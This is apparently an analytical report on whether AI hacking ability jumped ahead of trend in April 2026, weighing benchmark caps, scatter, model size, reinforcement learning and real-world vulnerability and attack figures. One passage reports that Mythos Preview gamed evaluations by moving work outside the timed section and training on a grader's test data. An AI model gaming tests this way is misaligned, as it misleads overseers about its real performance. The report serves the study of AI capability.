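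The correction matters most near the maximum. Suppose two models score 80% and 90% on a test whose real limit is 95%. Without the correction, the stronger model is 0.81 ahead in log-odds. Dividing both scores by 0.95 raises them to 84% and 95%, and the lead grows to 1.22. Setting the limit too low would therefore exaggerate the lead. But for CyberGym, Epoch AI suspects that the 95% limit is still too high and that the best models have already saturated the test.

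Score caps have little effect on the ExploitGym comparison because every score is low. Mythos Preview, with 157 successes, leads GPT-5.4, with 54, by 1.20 in log-odds without a cap and by 1.28 with a cap of 65%. Epoch AI also found that its results barely depended on the exact ExploitGym cap, as long as it was at least 50%. Score caps are therefore not a plausible source of the April gap.

### Release dates and hindsight

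Developers improve models continuously but release them a few times a year, so the public sees progress in steps. If ability doubles every 4.7 months and a company waits 9.4 months between releases, each new model has four times the horizon of the one before, even though the trend hasn't changed. When evaluators skip a model, the next step looks bigger. METR doesn't measure every release, and its tracker listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models without a measured horizon. Every release brings a step of some size, but someone who notices only the largest ones may think jumps are rare.

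These steps disappear when analysts compare each model with the trend line for its release date, but the choice of date matters. Mythos Preview's date is the day selected partners received it, whereas GPT-5.5 was generally available on its date. If Anthropic had released the same model two months later, it would have been five months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index instead of seven.

Hindsight makes an outlier look rarer than it is in another way. Nobody chose Mythos Preview at random and then asked whether it was unusual. It drew attention because its scores were so high. The fair question is how often at least one of the models people were watching would be this far ahead by chance. The table answers it for twelve independent models with normally distributed scatter, using Epoch AI's seven months and a doubling time of 4.7 months:

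| A typical model is within this factor of the trend | Chance that one particular model is at least 7 months ahead | Chance that at least one of 12 is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Less than 0.001% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 7% | 57% |

If the usual scatter is a factor of two, a series of twelve will more likely than not include an outlier like Mythos Preview. If the scatter is a factor of 1.5, such an outlier would still be fairly surprising.

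OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag scores had also jumped sharply only months earlier, between August and November 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that this jump had reshaped the company's internal planning. In July 2026 AISI described the April results as "some of the largest jumps" it had observed since testing began, which also implies that they had precedents.

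GPT-5.5 is a test less affected by hindsight, because people would have compared it with Mythos Preview however well it did. Ordinary scatter, with a typical factor of 1.5, would have about a 14% chance of producing its three-month lead on Epoch AI's index, so that lead is weak evidence of a break. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for its near-perfect results on AISI's long tasks.

### Can these problems explain the April gap?

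On AISI's suite, the equal token cap, simple scaffold and private tasks rule out several causes of a false jump. Luck and errors in the lengths of the long tasks remain possible causes. Even if those tasks took a quarter of their listed time, both models would have had horizons about three times the prediction. If models typically differ from the prediction by a factor of 1.5, the chance that two of twelve would land that far above it by luck is below one in a thousand. If they typically differ by a factor of two, the chance is about one in seven. AISI's earlier results suggest the smaller factor, so luck is an unlikely explanation, though these odds assume that the models are independent, and models from rival companies aren't fully independent.

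The seven-month lead on Epoch AI's index is easier to explain away. Hindsight and twofold scatter would be enough to produce it by themselves, and the early release date, the extra help on ExploitGym and the model's high cost could each account for part of it. The jump could also be larger than measured, because saturation and AISI's low token cap probably hid some of what the new models could do.

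## Why could attack ability jump while general ability rises steadily?

General AI ability was improving quickly but steadily when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. The record on Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, has climbed in a nearly straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. If the new models were close to this line, their hacking results might need no explanation beyond ordinary progress reaching the level at which long attacks start to work.

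Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, made part of this case in May 2026. His article *Misplaced panic over AI progress* responded to alarm over METR's latest time-horizon chart. He accepted that Mythos Preview was far better at coding than earlier models. But he pointed out that the chart covers only software tasks and requires only a 50% success rate, and that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the broader ECI.

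### Is Mythos Preview close to the general trend?

Epoch AI's table of general scores from 1 September 2026 has no entry for Mythos Preview, although Anthropic says Epoch AI tested the model before release. Marcus relied on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview, which he says is probably slightly too high.

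On 7 April Epoch AI's trend line stood at about 159.5. A score of 161 would put Mythos Preview 1.5 points above it, or a little over a month ahead. Epoch AI's 90% range for a new frontier model at that date is about 157 to 164. Epoch AI fitted the line partly to models released after Mythos Preview. A line fitted only to the eleven record-setting models from before April is slightly lower, at 158.8, which would put Mythos Preview about two months ahead. Those eleven models typically fall within about a point of the line, so 161 would be a strong result but not an extraordinary one. If the estimate is sound, Marcus is right about the frontier as a whole.

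But the estimate isn't independent of Anthropic. A commenter on Todd's article points out that Naam's graph converts values from Anthropic's own index to Epoch AI's scale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also notes that the graph's score for Claude 3 Opus, an older model, doesn't match the public one.

Mythos Preview can be five months ahead on Anthropic's index but only one or two months ahead on the ECI because Anthropic compares it with the company's own earlier models, which had been behind the frontier. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 in February, about 2 points below the trend line. Anthropic went from there to 161 in two months, a gain that would normally take about five. Mythos Preview was therefore a big jump for Anthropic but moved the frontier only slightly, and Todd thinks Anthropic may just have caught up.

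GPT-5.5 is a cleaner test because it has an official ECI score. It scored 158.7 when the trend line was at 160.1, which put it about a month behind in general ability, but it was about 3 months ahead on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mythos Preview was one or two months ahead in general ability and about 7 months ahead on the cyber index. Both models were therefore roughly four to six months further ahead in hacking than in general ability. The uncertainty is large, since the low end of Mythos Preview's interval on the cyber index is only 3 months ahead.

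A steady ECI therefore doesn't explain the cyber results by itself. The index may give too little weight to the skills that hacking needs. Todd's best guess is that mathematics largely determines scores at the upper end of Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (those that take many steps and use tools). If hacking depends mainly on coding and long independent work, hacking ability can speed up while an index weighted towards mathematics continues to rise steadily.

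### How steady progress can lead to sudden success

Epoch AI points out that a small gain in ability raises the score a lot on the benchmarks with the steepest S-shaped curves. Long attacks should have especially steep curves, because every step has to succeed.

Suppose that a model has the same chance p of completing each of the 32 steps in AISI's company-network range, that the steps are independent and that a single failure ends the attack. The chance of finishing is then p multiplied by itself 32 times, or p^32:

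| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Average number of steps completed | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 | 99% |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 71% |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 12% |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 | 0.06% |
| 99% | 72% | 27.2 | Less than 0.001% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 98%, it completes less than three times as many steps on average, but it finishes the range about fifteen times as often.

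This simple calculation roughly fits AISI's results. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten attempts, while the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times. Those averages correspond to success rates of about 95.3% and 97.6% per step. The first complete attack may have required only halving the failure rate per step.

Even so, halving the failures in the two months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is faster than the old trend. In the time-horizon formula with β at 1, halving the odds of failure on a task is the same as doubling the horizon, which took 4.7 months on AISI's trend. On these assumptions, the length of the chain explains why progress looked so sudden, but Mythos Preview still arrived nearly three months ahead of the trend.

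The steps in a real attack differ in difficulty, so a model that gets better at the hardest one can improve abruptly on a test even if most of its skills have hardly changed. If a model completes each of 31 easy steps 99.5% of the time and one hard step 20% of the time, it finishes 17% of its attempts. If the hard step alone improves to 80%, it finishes 68%. Anthropic saw a possible example of this when it tested models on known crashes in the Firefox browser. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed able to pick out the two most promising bugs but couldn't build an attack from them, and it did better once Anthropic removed them from the test. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successful attacks used those same two bugs.

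Agents can also retry a step that fails. A model with an 80% success rate per step would finish the 32-step chain in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. With two independent tries at each step, it would finish 27% of the time, and with three tries, 77%. A model that can notice its mistakes and recover from them is therefore much more likely to finish a long task. In practice, retries help less than these figures suggest, because a model often fails again for the same reason. On a defended network, a failed try might also alert someone.

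Todd considers whether models are learning general skills of planning and error correction. If so, progress on long tasks could keep getting faster, since a system that can correct its course over several weeks might also manage it over several months. A commenter on his article disagrees, arguing that a junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well isn't automatically as good as a senior one at running a years-long project.

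The results on ExploitBench show that chains can't account for everything. Mythos Preview triggered the fault in 1.4 times as many cases as GPT-5.5. If it had held the same advantage at each of the next two stages, it would have gained control outside the sandbox about 2.6 times as often as GPT-5.5. It did so in 21 cases, compared with 2 for GPT-5.5. The numbers are small, but they suggest that Mythos Preview was especially good at the later stages. This fits Anthropic's account. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they worried most about the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks for an attack and combine those blocks into a complete attack.

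### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had argued about sudden gains before. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models have but smaller ones lack, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

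Schaeffer and colleagues' main example was arithmetic. If a sum only counts when every digit is right, the score depends on many small successes in a row, as in the 32-step chain. When they rescored answers from GPT-3 models by how far each was from the correct one, the sharp jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that small test sets can make a rare ability look absent. The last column of the table shows how easily this could happen on a cyber range. A model that finishes about 3% of the time would fail all ten attempts in 71% of tests, so evaluators would probably record that it can't finish.

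For hacking, though, all-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice. An intruder who gets through 31 of 32 steps hasn't taken over the network, and a nearly finished exploit doesn't run any code. Partial progress can be useful to an attacker, since an intruder may be able to copy valuable data before the last step, and a human hacker might finish what a model started. But the practical danger can grow much more suddenly than the model's underlying ability.

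In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox calls this a threshold effect. He argues that the risk had been building for years, while sceptics could fairly say that there was evidence from benchmarks but none of real harm. That defence sounds reasonable until a model crosses the threshold. Fox adds that if Mythos Preview was on trend, this "just shows how steep the trendline is".

Measures that give partial credit, such as the average number of steps completed, can warn defenders earlier because they rise before the first complete attack. But partial credit wouldn't remove the seven-month lead seen in April. The curves behind Epoch AI's cyber index already allow for scores that rise sharply after a small gain in ability, so they should already have removed most of the threshold effect from that lead. Luck, flaws in the tests, or a change in how developers built the models might explain it.

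### More training on code

Much of reasoning models' skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded when it succeeds. This works best when a computer can check the result, such as by running tests on a program. An exploit is also easy to check, since it either works or doesn't. Marcus likewise expects Mythos Preview's methods to do best in coding and mathematics, where software can verify the answers. He credits much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and verifiers, more than to larger models.

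uberdavid, in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, thinks Anthropic gave Mythos Preview more reinforcement learning on code than any earlier model had received. The author, a machine-learning researcher, calls the post informed speculation and notes that Anthropic hasn't confirmed how it trained the model. Part of the case is that Mythos Preview found new ways to cheat on tests. According to Anthropic, it moved the work in one programming task outside the part that the test timed, and in a forecasting task it found the grader's test data and trained on that. uberdavid sees a common pattern in which the model finds an assumption the designers made and violates it. Much of hacking works the same way.

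Mythos Preview's uneven gains also suggest training on code as a cause. Anthropic reported that the model's score on CyberGym rose from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83%, while its score on a virology test rose from 48% to 57%. In a separate trial, biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and expert graders judged the overall results consistent with those of earlier models.

But developers had been using reinforcement learning on code since the first reasoning models, so AISI's 4.7-month trend already includes its effects. To cause a break, Anthropic would have had to use much more of it or make it much more effective, and no public figures show that it did either. Some coding results don't show a jump. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to speed up the training of a language model. Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times as fast, Opus 4.6 made it 34 times as fast and Mythos Preview made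 it 52 times as fast. The speedup doubled in the ten weeks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, then grew by only about half in the nine weeks before Mythos Preview.

### A larger class of model

Several outsiders think Mythos Preview is much larger than Anthropic's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* refers to leaked information about a new tier, called Capybara, above the company's Opus models. Todd estimates Mythos Preview is about five times as large because it costs about five times as much. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* cites its better memory for facts as another sign of its size. A speculative estimate on *My picture of the present in AI* gives Mythos Preview perhaps 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and Opus 4 perhaps 3 trillion.

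None of these clues is conclusive. A company can charge more because demand is high or because it has too few chips, and better recall could come from better training data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also discusses a guess that training took about 10^27 calculations, roughly in line with the long-run trend in training computation. If that guess is right, the model's size wouldn't have been unusual for the industry at the time, though it could still have been a leap for Anthropic.

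Nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 returned to the company's old trend line. This indirectly supports the idea that Mythos Preview's lead came from its size, since we'd expect such a return if the Opus models had stayed about as large as before.

Model size can't be the whole explanation. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview differed in hacking ability by about four months of progress, although checkpoints of one model normally have the same number of parameters. The difference apparently came from something Anthropic did later in training, perhaps more reinforcement learning.

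### More computation per attempt

A model can also do better because it spends more computation on each attempt, and Mythos Preview's attempts on ExploitBench were unusually expensive.

AISI's narrow suite provides some evidence against this cause, because both new models beat the trend there under the usual token cap. But a model with more active parameters does more computation for each token. If Mythos Preview is five times as large, it could be using around five times as much computation within the same cap, and then the test can't separate the effect of computation from the effect of size.

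Anthropic ran its own cyber benchmarks on Mythos Preview with extended thinking off and effort at the default level, though the model had a separate tool for reasoning between steps. It solved all 35 Cybench tasks in the test on each of ten tries, so it didn't need an unusual amount of written reasoning, at least for short puzzles. Long attacks may be different, because the model can use extra computation to retry failed steps.

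### Targeted cyber training

Anthropic says it did not train Claude Mythos Preview to hack, which would have been the simplest explanation for a jump in hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". A summary of that post (ypyl, 2026) reports that the abilities came from general improvements in code understanding and reasoning, without targeted training.

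Outsiders can't check this, and general and targeted training overlap. A programmer who learns to find and fix bugs also learns something about exploiting them, and a large collection of coding tasks will usually include some on security. Anthropic could truthfully say that it had no programme to teach hacking even if the model had practised many of the skills it requires.

The best evidence for some specialised training in hacking is that both new models were further ahead in hacking than in general ability. But training on code and long agentic tasks would produce the same pattern. Specialised training in hacking also wouldn't explain why Mythos Preview was five months ahead on Anthropic's index of general ability. It might have contributed, but most of the public record can be explained without it.

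### AI help with AI research

AI models could also have sped up the research that produced their successors. If so, each generation would help build the next one faster, and progress would keep accelerating.

In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than working without AI, and Anthropic put the average at about four times. In February, the median estimate for Opus 4.6 was two times, according to Todd. These estimates are only impressions. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the survey as an informal Slack poll with 130 responses, and Todd cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research puts the true increase from Mythos Preview nearer to 1.6 times.

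Progress also speeds up by less than staff productivity rises, because testing new ideas takes computation. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain, but the company estimates that overall progress would double only if the gain were about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. Greenblatt estimates a larger effect. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites his estimate that a fourfold gain would speed up overall progress by about 1.75 times.

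A simple formula makes these estimates easier to compare. If staff become u times as productive, suppose that progress becomes u^ε times as fast, where ε measures how much progress depends on researchers' work. Anthropic's estimate implies an ε of about 0.19, and Greenblatt's implies about 0.40:

| Increase in staff productivity | Speed of progress on Anthropic's estimate | Speed of progress on Greenblatt's estimate |
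|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Greenblatt, for Mythos Preview) | 1.09 times | 1.21 times |
| 2 times (staff, for Opus 4.6) | 1.14 times | 1.32 times |
| 4 times (staff, for Mythos Preview) | 1.30 times | 1.74 times |

Any help in building Mythos Preview would have come mostly from Opus 4.6 and earlier models, so the fourfold figure doesn't explain its jump. At 1.32 times the usual speed, a company gains about a third of a month for every month of work, so it would need almost two years to get seven months ahead. Even if Opus 4.6 had provided that much help for six months before April, a generous assumption for a model that came out in February, the gain would have been only about two months.

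Anthropic also concludes, from interviews with the people involved, that the gains came from human research without significant help from AI. It says it can't substantiate this publicly because the research is sensitive, but that it gave external reviewers more detail. Anthropic staff claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made several major research contributions. When the company followed up, it found the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind.

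All this concerns help from earlier models. Mythos Preview could still speed up work on later models, and Anthropic notes that it can't yet measure this effect. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that such feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

### Which causes predict a faster trend?

Each cause implies something different about the models that come afterwards:

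| Cause | Hacking ability | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| A larger class of model | A one-off jump, repeated only if developers move up another size | Also jumps |
| More reinforcement learning on code | A faster trend for as long as developers increase this training unusually quickly | Rises less, mainly through coding and mathematics |
| More computation per attempt | A one-off jump at each higher budget, with little change at equal cost | Jumps on other long tasks |
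| Targeted cyber training | A one-off jump once developers adopt it, or longer if they keep expanding it | Little change |
| AI help with AI research | A faster trend that may keep accelerating | Speeds up as well |

Todd thinks the most plausible explanations are luck or catching up, and an unusually large increase in training computation. He argues that such an increase brings future progress forward, but that a company can't keep raising computation at the same rate. Progress should then return to roughly its old speed, starting from a higher level.

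Reinforcement learning could produce a longer speed-up, because developers may be able to expand it for several years before it takes up most of their computing power. For example, the faster growth that began with the reasoning models of late 2024 has lasted almost two years on the general index. General ability and hacking both sped up then. In the April results, however, hacking moved further ahead than the general index did, which fits training on code better than it fits AI help with research.

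A series of one-off jumps can also look like a faster trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos Preview wasn't a break from trend, given its size and the time since the last model. He does think developers' renewed ability to increase model size is a break. If they can keep moving to larger models at short intervals, each new size will bring a separate jump, and the average growth rate will rise. If size stalls again because of cost or a shortage of chips, the lead gained in April could remain while growth returns to its old rate.

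## Does work on real software show the same jump?

On real software, Mythos Preview's lead over earlier models is very large in exploit development and more modest in vulnerability discovery. One reason Anthropic turned to searching real software is that benchmarks built from known vulnerabilities may partly test a model's memory. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit old Linux vulnerabilities, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases, which can't happen with a bug nobody has reported. Counts of actual attacks are poor evidence about the April jump because few attackers had access to a model this strong.

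### More vulnerabilities and more searching

Epoch AI looked at 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. It counted their publicly recorded vulnerabilities rated High or Critical, the top two severity levels. The count was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.62 times the baseline in May. Epoch AI expected further growth because vulnerabilities enter the public record some time after discovery.

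These organisations would probably have found more vulnerabilities even with an older model, because they were searching harder. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the total. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 and got several dozen findings. At that price, $100 million would pay for 5,000 searches of that size.

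In an invented example, a program has 100 hidden vulnerabilities that are all equally hard to find. On each run, an old model has a 1% chance of finding any particular one, and a new model has a 3% chance. The table gives the number each model would find on average:

| Model | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 26 | 63 |
| New model | 60 | 95 |

A company that adopts the new model and also pays for 100 runs instead of 30 goes from 26 finds to 95, about the same proportional rise as in May. The new model alone would have raised the number of finds to 60, and the extra runs alone would have raised it to 63. Someone who saw only the totals of 26 and 95 couldn't tell which change mattered more.

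Some of April's records may also come from earlier searches with older tools. Partners received Mythos Preview on 7 April, and companies usually fix a vulnerability before they publish it. That same day, Carlini and colleagues wrote that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found with the model.

Later figures don't extend Epoch AI's monthly series. In May, according to The Decoder, Anthropic's Logan Graham said that Glasswing partners had found many thousands of vulnerabilities estimated to be of high or critical severity within weeks, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year. The UK government's Project DROMOS uses frontier AI to search government code, and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reported in November that its pilot had uncovered hundreds of potential issues. Neither figure is accompanied by a count of how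 many an older model would have found for the same money.

### Tests with the same number of runs

A fairer comparison gives the old and new models the same code and the same number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues did this with roughly a thousand open-source projects. They ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a test can feed data into a program, and graded the worst crash it caused on a scale of five levels:

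| Result | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes at levels 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Crashes at levels 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Full control of the program (level 5) | 0 | 10 |

The lower levels mostly test discovery, since the model has to find a bug before it can trigger it. Mythos Preview's odds of causing such a crash were about 2.4 times as high as Opus 4.6's. If β is 1, doubling the odds of success corresponds to doubling the time horizon, so this increase equals about six months of progress on AISI's trend of one doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, so it was about four months ahead of that trend.

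XBOW, a security-testing company, had ten experts try Mythos Preview and reached a similar result. The Decoder reports that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could also read the source code. XBOW's chart suggests that earlier models missed between a sixth and a third of the vulnerabilities. If so, the improvement equals four to seven months of progress, which is two to five months more than expected from the trend.

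These conversions are rough, and neither test measures only discovery. Epoch AI classes XBOW's web test as an exploit benchmark, and the upper levels of Anthropic's scale give credit for exploitation. But both estimates are smaller than the seven-month lead on Epoch AI's index, which mostly measures exploit development.

Equal numbers of runs also don't mean equal costs. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that price, if the models use similar numbers of tokens, a defender could run Opus 4.6 five times on every entry point for the price of one Mythos Preview run. Five fully independent runs would crash about 1,200 entry points, twice Mythos Preview's total. The real number would be lower, perhaps much lower, because a model tends to miss the same bugs each time. But Opus 4.6 might still come close to matching Mythos Preview on simple crashes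 at equal cost. XBOW likewise found that Mythos Preview wasn't the best model on its benchmarks after adjusting for estimated operating costs.

Extra runs would help much less with the severe crashes. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once in 7,000 runs and never got higher, so even five times as many runs would probably produce only a few crashes at that level.

### Could earlier models have found the same bugs?

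The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. If small models could also have found them unaided, Mythos Preview's discoveries would be due more to Anthropic's effort than to the model's ability.

Recognising a bug in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole codebase, mainly because of false alarms. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code), five of which are vulnerable, and a small model flags 90% of the vulnerable functions and 10% of the sound ones. If someone shows it one of the five, it will probably spot the bug. If it searches the whole program, it will flag four or five real bugs and about 1,000 false alarms, and someone has to check them all. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there would be only about ten false alarms.

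AISLE's claim still has some merit because a search of a large codebase splits easily into small pieces. Anthropic split its searches by asking each agent to focus on a different file. A cheap model could go through the files in the same way, and several might check one another's results. Settling the matter would require running small models over the complete codebases and counting the real bugs and false alarms they report on a fixed budget. That would be much stronger evidence than small models recognising several bugs that Anthropic had already singled out.

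The sceptics' other main evidence comes from curl, a widely used library for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited codebases in the world. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four others that turned out to be false. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding issues than earlier tools.

Several AI code scanners had reportedly searched curl before Mythos Preview did, so the bugs that AI finds easily had probably been fixed already. Nobody knows how many were left. Mythos Preview found one vulnerability, which is a poor result if ten remained but the best possible result if there was only one. Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, which seems right for curl. Most software hasn't had that much attention, so a new model could find far more elsewhere,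 but an older model might too.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a video-processing library. The FFmpeg bug had escaped human reviewers and years of fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes. The age of these bugs is good evidence that Mythos Preview can find what people and fuzzers miss, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would have missed them. Testing that for the OpenBSD bug would require giving Opus 4.6 the same thousand runs that Mythos Preview had.

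Opus 4.6 was already good at finding bugs. Anthropic had used it to find 112 in the Firefox browser, all of them real. In March 2026, the month before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic said Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. There was therefore less room for a large jump in finding vulnerabilities than in exploiting them.

### Precision, severity and chaining

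Reports from Glasswing partners are favourable, but few compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. The security company Palo Alto Networks wrote that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks. That claim covers several models, including OpenAI's, so it is weak evidence of a jump by Mythos Preview. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, did call Mythos Preview better than its predecessors. All these companies received free credits from Anthropic, so Epoch AI doesn't treat them as neutral.

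Mythos Preview's clearer advantage may be in precision, the share of reported vulnerabilities that are real. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the curl maintainers both said it produced few false positives. For curl, "few" must refer to the total, since four of the five reports were false. In a stronger example from XBOW, earlier models had reported only false positives in Chrome's V8 sandbox, while Mythos Preview found real vulnerabilities there.

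Epoch AI attributes part of this precision to exploit development. A working attack proves that the weakness is real, so people spend less time checking the model's reports. A jump in exploit development could make discovery more productive even if the model found no more bugs. The benefit should be smaller for bugs that only crash a program, because standard tools can already confirm those. Such confirmation is probably why all of Opus 4.6's Firefox reports held up.

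The model also has to judge how serious each vulnerability is. Human experts reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports for Anthropic and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues give no comparable figure for Opus 4.6, so we can't tell whether the new model judges severity better than the old one. Anthropic sends the most severe bugs to its reviewers first, and agreement could be lower on less severe ones.

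Rating each bug's severity in isolation can be misleading. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noted that Mythos Preview could chain several low-severity bugs into a high-severity exploit, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix. Chaining bugs also draws on exploit development.

XBOW rated Mythos Preview only "fair" at threat modelling (working out what attacks a system faces) and "mediocre" at judging whether commands were safe. It also found that access to a running system often mattered more than access to source code, because many vulnerabilities come from how people configure and combine software. A count of bugs in source code leaves out many of these.

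### Working exploits

Anthropic's tests on Firefox show a much bigger gap than any of the discovery results. Opus 4.6 had found bugs in Firefox 147, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. When Anthropic asked the model to turn these bugs into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

Anthropic then turned the exercise into a formal test, described in *Firefox 147*. A model receives crashes in 50 categories, all discovered by Opus 4.6, and gets five attempts per category. In 250 attempts, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits (72%) and gained partial control another 29 times. Opus 4.6 had succeeded in less than 1% of its earlier attempts. It could find these bugs but hardly exploit them, so its limitation was in exploit development.

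Converted into months as before, this gap amounts to more than three years of progress in two months, far more than on any other measure. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes came from two bugs, which probably explains the size of the gap, since a model that learns to exploit those two can go from almost no successes to a high score. After Anthropic removed the two bugs, Mythos Preview still beat every earlier model by exploiting four others. On ExploitGym, which covers a much wider range of vulnerabilities, the gap was smaller but still about tenfold.

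In the Firefox comparison, Opus 4.6's several hundred attempts weren't part of the formal test, so differences in setup could account for some of the gap. The target also lacked Firefox's process sandbox and other layers of defence, so a successful exploit in the test would not by itself have taken over a real user's computer.

Mythos Preview did go further on other software. Carlini and colleagues report that it found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. One browser exploit also got past the sandboxes. The model sometimes failed, as when it found a serious flaw in a program that runs virtual machines but couldn't build a working exploit. Outsiders couldn't check most of these claims in April, because Anthropic was withholding details until maintainers had fixed the bugs. Anthropic published cryptographic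 fingerprints of its documents so that it could later prove it already had them.

Smart contracts hold money, so researchers can measure exploits of them in dollars. Cheng and colleagues tested models in simulation on 12 contracts whose real-world exploits came to light after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview took $35 million, $15 million more than the next best model. Cheng and colleagues estimate that simulated revenue doubled every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. That would be a faster trend, but 12 contracts are too few to establish it because a single rich contract can change the total substantially.

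### What the attack figures show

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find and exploit vulnerabilities overnight, and had a complete working exploit by the morning. If criminals could do the same, a jump in exploit development might soon lead to more attacks. Figures from the NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, give some idea of whether it has. The table combines those in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* with the previous year's, from Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents*:

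| Period | Reports received | Incidents that needed NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to August 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| September 2025 to August 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

If the NCSC counted both years the same way, nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, although reports rose by 6%. The fall is weak evidence against a jump in ability because seven of the twelve months in the second period came before Mythos Preview, and Anthropic then restricted the model to selected organisations.

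In large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: exploitation of public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of remote services. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, none of the AI use the NCSC observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, has taken this view since the spring. He called models like Mythos "warning shots" but argued that they were exposing more vulnerabilities and "not finding new attacks", Clarke reported in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*. In remarks prepared for the launch of the annual review on 3 November, he warned of "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", which he blamed on old vulnerabilities that attackers could now find and exploit on a vastly larger scale. The Straits Times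 quoted these remarks in *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

Horne's view fits any of the three readings of the April results, because he is describing the kind of attack that AI makes possible, while the trend lines measure how well models carry out attacks. A model could become ten times better at exploiting old types of weakness without inventing anything. In December, the NCSC itself published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

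By then, the NCSC was also seeing more AI-driven attacks. On 24 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had observed this rise since September. Six days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to a digest of news reports by ASPI (2026), an Australian think tank.

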